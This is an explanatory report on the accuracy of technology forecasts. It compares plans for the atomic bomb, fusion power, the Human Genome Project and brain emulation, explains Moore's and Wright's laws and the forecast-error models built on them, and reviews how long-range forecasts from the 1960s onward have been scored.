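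The plans also underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Bush explained that the estimate for an efficient bomb had risen from 5–10 kg to 25 kg in six months, which made the plants larger and more expensive. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium, nearly six times the MAUD Committee's figure. The National Academy of Sciences had given a range of 2 to 100 kg, because nobody could measure the relevant property of uranium-235 well until they had separated more of it. That range included the actual amount but was too wide to design a plant with.

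Forecasts became more precise as the unknowns disappeared. At the end of 1944, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* gave around 1 August 1945 as the date the first uranium bomb would be ready. The United States dropped it on 6 August.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In the magnetic approach, magnets confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at over 100 million degrees. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan with five schedules for different levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration power plant would operate in 1990. At the next three, it would operate in 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest, practical fusion power might never arrive.

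Funding grew until the early 1980s and then fell. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it never provided the money, and nobody has built the plant. For most of the time since, the American programme has received less than the lowest of the five funding levels. In 1997 the European experiment JET achieved the best-known result of the period, producing fusion power equal to about two-thirds of the power used to heat its plasma.

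Supporters of fusion often cite the plan as evidence that the dates slipped because governments did not provide the money. The record is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that more money would have produced a power plant by 1998. The plan's dates were conditional on funding that did not come through, so we can't tell whether they were accurate.

Researchers also met two surprises that the planners of 1976 could not have scheduled and that more money would not have prevented. Experiments around 1980 showed that plasmas lost heat faster as researchers heated them harder. In 1982 a German team found a mode of operation in which the plasma held its heat about twice as well, and most later designs depend on it.

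ITER, a much larger international experiment in France, provides some evidence about engineering. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016, and they later moved the date to 2025. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed starting research in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The machine will be more complete in 2034 than the earlier plans required for a first plasma, but the project has still slipped by well over a decade. The immediate causes included parts of the vacuum vessel that did not fit together precisely and cracks in cooling pipes. Governments had paid for these parts, so underfunding is a poor explanation for the delay.

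### The Human Genome Project

In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in total, to map and sequence human DNA. The Human Genome Project officially began in October 1990 and finished in April 2003, two and a half years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

This estimate assumed that the cost of sequencing would fall sharply. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and sequencing one base cost several dollars in 1990. At $3 a base, reading the genome once would have cost $9 billion, three times the budget. The planners aimed to reduce the cost to 50 cents a base before sequencing on a large scale, which would bring the total to $1.5 billion. They spent the early years on maps, better methods and the smaller genomes of organisms such as yeast.

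The plan therefore depended on greatly improving a process that already worked. Researchers had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s and had read a viral genome of about 170,000 bases by 1984. The remaining work was mostly repetition, so they could use the number of finished bases and the cost per base to measure how far they were from the end. Extra money helped directly because laboratories could buy more machines. When the scientist Craig Venter announced a competing private effort in 1998, the public project moved its deadline up to 2003.

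The definition of success also mattered. The planners had agreed on a standard that left out highly repetitive stretches of the genome, which the machines of the time could not read reliably. The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but about 8% of the whole genome was still missing, and another group of researchers filled in the rest only in 2022. If the planners had promised every base, the project would have been 17 years late.

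### The roadmap for brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into three capabilities. Scanning means preparing a brain, slicing it and imaging it in enough detail. Translation means turning the images into a model by tracing each cell, finding the connections and estimating how each part behaves. Simulation means running the model with a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap's milestones start with partial emulations and a simple worm, followed by insects or snails, then mice, and finally humans.

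The requirements for all three depend on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll at their workshop, participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that scans at these levels would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. They also estimated how much computing each level would take to run a human brain in real time, and when $1 million would buy it.

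| Level | What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections and firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also currents and voltages within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
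| 10 | The behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The two sets of years come from different trends in computing power per dollar, which grows tenfold every 6.4 years in the ordinary-computer estimate and every 3.7 years in the supercomputer estimate. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing as level 4, or four tenfold increases, which adds about 26 years on the first trend and 15 on the second. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings every date forward by about 19 and 11 years, respectively.

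The supercomputer estimate was too optimistic. Frontier, the first machine to exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost around $600 million, not $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom had considered computing easier to forecast than other parts of the plan. They thought progress was hardest to predict in areas specific to emulation, such as inferring how a neuron behaves from its image, because few researchers worked on them and no large market supported them.

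### From assumptions to a distribution of dates

The roadmap's tables say when computers might be fast enough, but computers are only one of the requirements. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined the requirements into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 scenarios followed the same steps:

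1. Draw the level of detail needed, centred on roughly level 5, and look up the computing it requires.
2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future path for computer prices by resampling past data and fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off eventually. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which large-scale scanning research begins.
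5. Add a scanning time, from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years.
6. Add a time for the neuroscience to the same starting year, from a broader distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates, since an emulation needs all of them.

For example, suppose hardware is ready in 2055 and research starts in 2030. If scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 35, they are ready in 2042 and 2065, so the emulation arrives in 2065.

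The median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware arrived last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The dates exclude the 20% of scenarios in which computers never became good enough for emulation, so the model's overall probability of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, not 50%. That estimate also assumes that the neuroscience has a solution, which Sandberg said he could not put a probability on.

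The choice of curve for computer prices matters far more than the spread of dates suggests. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, the median rose by 51 years to 2115, with the middle half of the dates between 2101 and 2129. The exponential followed the slower long-run trend and missed a speed-up after 2000. The middle halves of the dates from the two curves do not overlap, so neither distribution reflects how unsure a reader should be. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", which is hard to accept given this shift. He was more cautious elsewhere, describing the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

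His estimate for neuroscience has the weakest basis. He compared scanning to other engineering projects that scaled up a measurement, such as genome sequencing. He had no such comparison for interpretation. Researchers would have to learn a lot about the problem before they knew which past projects resembled it, so the reference class would appear, he wrote, "too late to be useful".

### Is there a clear metric?

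The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, disputes the claim that brain emulation has a clear measure of distance from success. He takes the measure to be progress towards a complete connectome, a diagram of the connections between neurons. This diagram leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without altering the diagram. Researchers mapped the connections between the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but more than three decades later they had little idea what most of those connections do.

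Part of this criticism does not apply to the roadmap, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not assume that a connectome was enough. Levels 5 and 6 include much of the chemistry that Mandelbaum describes. The roadmap also lists the required level of detail as a main uncertainty and proposes to settle it by comparing small emulations with real nervous systems. But the criticism of the metric is sound, because researchers can't turn the amount they have scanned into a percentage of the work without knowing which level they need. Between levels 4 and 10, the computing requirement grows by a factor of 10²⁵, and the projected date for running an emulation on ordinary computers moves 159 years later.

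Mandelbaum also argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular biology. If it does, an emulation might lack feelings, and perhaps the desires it would need to act on its own. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside consciousness and personal identity as criteria and concentrated on whether the emulation behaves like the original brain.

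Progress since the roadmap has been uneven in the way Mandelbaum's argument would suggest. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it that year to build a simple simulation of the brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with over 500 million connections, about one two-millionth of the 10¹⁵ that the roadmap estimates for a human brain.

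These are large advances in scanning and in tracing cells, which is one part of translation. The fly simulation is still far from an emulation. It gives nearly all neurons the same electrical properties and does not learn, so it could not reproduce what a particular fly had learned. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately, but by 2025 researchers had not produced a generally accepted emulation of even the worm.

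### Where the plans were strong and weak

The table below rates each plan on the six properties as it stood when written. The ratings are rough judgments, and knowing the outcomes makes it hard to rate the plans fairly.

| Property | Bomb, 1941 | Fusion, 1976 | Genome, 1990 | Emulation, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Breakdown into parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
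| Known relation from inputs to results | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Measure of distance remaining | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| List of unknowns, with experiments | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data from earlier cases | No | No | Partly | No |

The genome plan has the best ratings and was the only one to meet both its date and its budget. All four plans broke the work into parts, so the breakdown does not explain the difference. The fusion and emulation plans also listed their unknowns carefully, but this was not enough to make their dates reliable. Unlike the others, the genome project had a central process that already worked on a small scale, so its planners knew the cost per unit and could count the units left.

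The bomb fits this pattern less well. Its planners had no working barrier and no precedent, yet the National Academy's date was right. An unusually large budget made up for the missing knowledge, but only because the unsolved problems were in engineering and several methods could each supply some of the uranium. Building three plants instead of one would not have helped if the physicists had been wrong about whether uranium-235 would explode. Emulation may face a similar scientific problem. If nobody can infer how a neuron behaves from its image, buying more microscopes will enlarge the map without producing a working model.

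## When can a technology's trend be projected without a plan?

The plans for the bomb, fusion power and brain emulation had to estimate dates or prices for machines that nobody had built. Firms have sold solar panels, memory chips and plastics for decades, so a forecaster can extrapolate from their past prices without knowing what engineers will do next. This works only if whatever lowered costs in the past continues to do so at a similar rate.

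### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for the general claim that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the initial cost, *t* is the time in years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves roughly every seven years.

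Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed in 1936 that costs depend on how many units people have made so far:

*p* = *p*₁ × *Z*^*ω*

In this formula *Z* is cumulative production, *p*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *ω* is a negative number. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^*ω*, so if *ω* is −0.32, for example, the cost falls by 20%.

If a government doubles its orders for solar panels, Wright's law implies that prices will fall sooner, while Moore's law implies that they will follow the same path as before. But the two laws make identical forecasts when cumulative production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If it grows at a rate *r*, then *Z* = *Z*₀e^(*rt*), and substituting this into Wright's law gives Moore's law with *μ* = *ωr*.

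Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. In hindcasts, Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Its extra variable had probably let it fit noise. The choice of law made little difference overall, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

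*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even with the actual figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it adds little to a forecast based on time alone. For solar panels, the growth rate of cumulative production (*r*) was 0.318 and the Wright's law exponent (*ω*) was −0.380. Their product is −0.121, the same rate of change measured directly from prices.

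A forecaster who expects business as usual can therefore use Moore's law and ignore production. Wright's law is more useful for deciding how many panels to buy, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stressed that researchers have established only a correlation. Lower prices may also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper.

### How large will the error be?

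Earlier studies usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated each year's deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is its average yearly change (the drift), and *nₜ* is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. If *K* is 0.15, the cost typically ends the year about 15% above or below what the drift alone would give. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20% this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price.

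To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies the estimate by *τ* and adds the result to the latest log cost. The forecast can miss for two reasons:

- **Future shocks accumulate.** Each shock has variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so *τ* years contribute *τK*².
- **The estimate of the drift is wrong.** An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimate by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

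Future shocks are independent of the past shocks that distorted the estimate, so the forecaster can add the two parts:

Variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

A forecast ten years ahead that uses five yearly changes has a variance of *K*²(10 + 100/5) = 30*K*², so its standard error is about 5.5*K*. With 20 yearly changes, the variance falls to 15*K*² and the standard error to 3.9*K*. Even an unlimited history would leave a standard error of 3.2*K*, because nobody can predict the future shocks. When a forecast extends further ahead than its record goes back, most of the variance comes from estimating the drift.

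The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, and five changes are too few to estimate it accurately. Large misses are therefore more common than under a normal distribution. With *m* = 5, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², is twice what the formula gives.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many are industrial chemicals, and the rest include computer hardware, energy, food and household goods. Their rates of improvement vary widely, and the technologies that improve faster tend to improve less steadily.

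| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | −5% | 0.02 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |

The researchers made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They then divided each error by *K*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), which puts the errors of a one-year forecast for milk and a 20-year forecast for transistors on the same scale. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for all 53 technologies should follow a single distribution.

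The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They changed the model so that part of each shock, *θ*, carries over into the following year:

*yₜ* − *yₜ₋₁* = *μ* + *vₜ* + *θvₜ₋₁*

With *θ* = 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly every horizon, and the rescaled errors fitted the single distribution. The central forecast stays the same, but the range around it is wider. For the ten-year forecast, the standard error rises from 5.5*K* to about 7.1*K* when the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, and from 3.9*K* to about 5.2*K* when it is estimated from 20.

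The agreement in size is the weaker evidence, because Farmer and Lafond chose *θ* to produce it. Estimates of *θ* from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which their tests rejected, so the value they chose may compensate for other faults in the model. The growth of errors over time is better evidence, because a single adjustable number had to fit 20 horizons.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving. They excluded 13 that were not, including nuclear power, petrol and cane sugar, so the error distribution is probably too narrow for a technology that might stall.

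Their forecast for solar panels has done well so far. Using 33 yearly changes, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their method gives a central forecast for 2023 of about $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars, or roughly $0.39 in 2023 dollars. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) gives the actual price that year as $0.31. The two prices come from different series, but the actual price was about 20% below the forecast, well within the standard error of roughly a factor of two.

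### Trends compared with experts

The usual alternative to projecting a trend is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for a range of likely costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such forecasts with those from four methods based on Moore's or Wright's law. They checked forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies against costs in 2019.

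The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers, the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. However, for five of the six, both the models and the experts overestimated the cost.

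This is a small test, and none of its forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. The six technologies were also not independent, because policies favouring clean energy affected several of them at once. Those policies may explain why the models underestimated progress here, whereas technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted at the longest horizons.

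Experts have also made large errors elsewhere, both pessimistic and optimistic. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price that battery packs reached in 2024. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

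In both cases, a forecaster could have consulted a series of past prices. Experts have even less evidence when a technology is too new to have such a series, and the results of Meng and colleagues give little reason to trust their forecasts more in that situation.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*. In their model, a technology consists of linked parts, and an engineer who changes one part also has to change the parts linked to it. The engineer tries random new versions of this whole cluster and keeps a new version only if it is cheaper than the current one.

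Improvements become harder to find as the cost falls, especially when clusters are large. In the simplest version of the model, a trial's chance of success is proportional to the current cost to the power *d*, where *d* is the number of parts in a cluster. Once the cost has fallen to a tenth of its original level, success is ten times rarer if *d* is 1 and 100,000 times rarer if *d* is 5. The cost ends up proportional to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of trials. Doubling the number of trials reduces the cost by 50% when *d* is 1, by 21% when it is 3 and by 13% when it is 5.

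This has the same form as Wright's law if the number of trials grows in step with production. The model leaves out wages, regulation and organised research, but it suggests why solar panels might improve faster than power stations in which every system affects several others. Modularity helps managers keep a single project on budget, and it may also help a whole industry reduce its costs.

Geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, has many such links. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, identified all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years and found cost data for 206. The cost per watt of capacity rose by about 20% with each doubling of total capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 3% to 41%. The researchers interviewed 51 experts to find out why, and many pointed out that projects need specialists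 who depend on one another's work and that every underground reservoir requires its own design. Developers had also used the hottest and most accessible sites first, which would raise costs even if engineers were learning quickly.

Cost trends differ widely between countries, which the global figure doesn't show. With each doubling of national capacity, costs fell by 18% in the United States but rose by 53% in New Zealand. Global and American data would thus lead to opposite forecasts for the same technology. The trend also depends on what is measured. The geothermal series that Farmer and Lafond used was one of the steadiest declines in their data, but it was for electricity rather than plant construction, so both results may be right.

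Researchers face similar choices with electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. According to *The structure of technological learning* (2026), projections of electrolyser costs can differ significantly even when they use the same learning rate, depending on how far researchers assume experience with one design, region or component lowers costs for another.

### Trends that broke

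Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three after the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s. Over roughly the same period, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000. Both technologies were new in the 1950s, and neither had a record that could have shown which would become cheaper.

Other trends changed after a promising start. Terzi and Nicoli collected data on 4,405 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. Someone who extended that decline in 1972 would have expected a cost below $2,000 by 1992. Instead, the Apollo programme ended, the United States retired its largest rocket, and the cost stayed near its early-1970s level until the early 1990s. It then started falling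 again and reached $3,868 in 2025.

Over the whole period, the cost fell by 21% for each doubling of the payload sent into orbit, close to the rate for many manufactured goods. Before 1995, the average cost fell only because customers moved to cheaper rockets, while costs within each family of rockets rose. Since then, the average has fallen both because customers switched rockets and because existing rockets improved. Wright's law fits the totals fairly well, but a forecaster in 1972 could not have learned from it that progress depended on governments continuing to pay for enormous rockets.

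A theory would have helped in forecasting the clock speed of computer chips, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's fastest Pentium processors ran at 100 megahertz in 1994 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling in speed about every two years. At that rate, speeds would have passed 140 gigahertz by 2014, but Intel's fastest desktop processors that year ran at little more than 4 gigahertz.

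The earlier growth in clock speed had depended on a relationship that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. Smaller transistors could work at a lower voltage, so designers could make them switch faster without making the chip hotter. In the mid-2000s, designers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because too much current would leak through the transistors. Heat then limited clock speed, although the number of transistors on a chip continued to grow. Past clock speeds contained no sign of this limit, but someone who knew Dennard's theory could have watched the voltage for signs of it.

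### What a forecaster needs instead of a theory

The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include those for technologies whose trends changed. They concluded that these changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. A long record can therefore replace a causal theory for someone who needs a range of likely costs and can tolerate some misses, such as an investor with money in many technologies. A firm that depends on a single technology has more to gain from a theory, because the average error for 53 technologies does not show which one will stall next.

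More data cannot make up for a measure whose meaning changes. A kilowatt-hour is the same in 2020 as in 1980, but televisions have changed, so their price understates how much they have improved. Even the price of electricity mixes technical progress with the cost of making power stations cleaner and safer. Farmer and Lafond kept price series with these flaws because excluding them would have left little data, and they expected better measures to improve the forecasts. The problem is worse for quantities without a natural unit, such as AI capability.

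The record also has to be long enough to support the forecast. Mueller and colleagues cite advice to use data covering at least three doublings of capacity. The dataset behind many earlier studies of geothermal costs covered only 0.3 doublings, and two global studies estimated that costs rise by 29% to 100% per doubling. Three doublings can take a few years for a new product and several decades for an established one, so a record's length in years alone is a poor guide to how much a forecaster can learn from it.

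Finally, almost all of this evidence concerns products that people could already make. The record for solar panels starts with cells that worked but cost $256 per watt, and the question for decades afterwards was how far their price would fall. Fusion power has no such record to extend because nobody can yet build a working fusion power plant.

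## How accurate have technology forecasts of ten years or more been?

Since the 1960s, futurists, military planners and panels of scientists have predicted many inventions, such as fusion power, that had no price history to extrapolate from. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so researchers can compare the predictions with what happened.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds projects that may take decades to show results, so its staff wanted to know how far they could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for scored records of such forecasts and gave seven reasons why it was difficult to learn much from them.

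Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could fit this description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have a million people by 2000, but the researchers who checked it found figures only for other years and had to guess.

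Forecasters also usually didn't say how confident they were, or used words such as "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. Most studies had no baseline, such as a simple poll or an extended trend, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, a good record may only reflect easy questions, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since even the people who wrote and funded the best-known studies apparently never checked the results.

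Muehlhauser's last two reasons are that few studies could show why one group of forecasts did better than another, and that past forecasters may have answered different questions and had different training from today's forecasters. Vague wording and missing data mainly reduce the number of forecasts that researchers can score. The lack of a baseline is more serious, because a success rate of 40% could be impressive or poor depending on the questions.

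### Predictions from the 1960s

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a baffling prediction), with 3 for innovations that had not happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

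About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Because the ratings were averaged, a forecast passed if four experts gave it 1 and the other four gave it 3, even though half of them thought it had not come true.

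Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compared this result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that the 100 innovations were very likely. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they considered that many likely. Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. Each of the 100 very likely innovations should therefore have had a probability above 83%.

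At 90% for each innovation, their Brier score would be:

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener would have scored 0.29 even if "a great likelihood" meant 65%, the low end of what Muehlhauser thought it might mean. They were therefore overconfident on either reading, although these scores don't show whether they were better than their contemporaries at picking innovations.

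In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published a forecasting study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 61 of the study's forecasts and counted 11 (18%) as successful.

Some of the failures are debatable. The study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the forecast was 42 years too late if read literally. The panel presumably had a more advanced weapon in mind, and nobody can score the forecast fairly without knowing which one.

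### A larger sample

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study after seeing her team's earlier work on technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. The researchers took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. Only 128 concerned technology, and the others covered population, economics, energy, the environment and natural resources.

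A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. By this measure, 35% of all the forecasts and 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
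| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Trend forecasts did far better than expert forecasts in the table, but the two kinds came from different documents and covered different subjects. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The experts might have done much better if they had answered the same questions as the trend forecasts.

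### Do long-term forecasts beat a guess?

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied about 300 forecasts from the earlier defence project. They found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. They also found statistical evidence that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, cites this result as a reason to doubt predictions about the far future.

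The team later expanded the project to 1,055 checked forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), six of the eight methods were significantly more accurate than guessing in this larger set, and short-term forecasts were still the most accurate. Mullins's 2018 study found that every method was more accurate than guessing and that accuracy did not depend on the forecast's time horizon.

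These results conflict partly because it is hard to define a guess. In the 2018 study, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the allowed period lasts 1 + 0.6*t* years, so the chance that the event falls within it is:

Chance of success = (1 + 0.6*t*)/59

Averaged over all lengths from 1 to 36 years, this comes to 21%. However, the study contained no forecasts shorter than ten years, and longer forecasts have a wider target. Applying the same formula to each range of lengths gives a different picture. (The success rates below exclude 12 forecasts with extreme errors, as Mullins did in her statistical tests.)

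| Length of forecast | Actual success rate | Success rate of a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 31% |

The figures for a guess are approximate because they assume that every length within a range is equally common. They suggest that forecasters lost most of their advantage at longer horizons. The success rate stayed level because the scoring rule became more lenient.

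The statistical test was also too weak to show that every method beat a guess. Mullins tested whether each method did worse than a guess, and took the lack of strong evidence for this as proof that it did better. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in this test, below the 21% for a guess. The other four methods in the table clearly exceeded 21%.

The result also depends on the 59-year range in which an event could happen. The formula gives a guess a 32% chance of success for a 30-year forecast, but the chance would be 19% with a 100-year range and 48% with a 40-year range. Mullins also assumed that every event eventually happens, but 44% of the predicted events had not happened, so the formula overstates how often guesses would succeed. Muehlhauser found the baselines in both the 2013 and 2018 studies unconvincing. Little evidence therefore supports either the claim that long-term forecasts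 are worse than guesses or the claim that they are much better.

### One forecast under two rules

In 1978, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. This was not a technology forecast, but it shows how much the scoring rule matters. Muehlhauser uses it as an example in the notes Open Philanthropy published with his review.

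One way to score the forecast is to compare its value for 1990 with the actual figure. The forecast was 3.3 percentage points too low, an error of about 6% of the actual figure, so it succeeds under a rule that allows a 10% error.

Mullins scored it by timing instead. Because the forecast covered 12 years, it could be off by up to 3.6 years and still count as correct, so the employment rate had to reach the predicted level between mid-1986 and mid-1993. The rate had already reached 55% in 1985, so the forecast failed. The timing rule makes sense for an event such as the first flight of a new aircraft, but under it a good estimate of a slowly changing quantity can count as a failure.

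Scoring forecasts by their timing error can penalise predictions that something will stay the same. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so one study counted the forecast as wrong by 13 years. The study also gave a timing error of zero to some forecasts that did not predict a date. One was that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which was correct but probably easier to predict than the arrival of a new technology.

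The success rate for this collection depends on whether a forecast's timing counts. Of the 423 forecasts left after Mullins removed the 12 with extreme errors, 56% had come true at some point, but only 36% had done so close enough to the predicted date. Someone who wants to know which technologies are possible might prefer the higher figure, but a government deciding when to build a factory needs the lower one.

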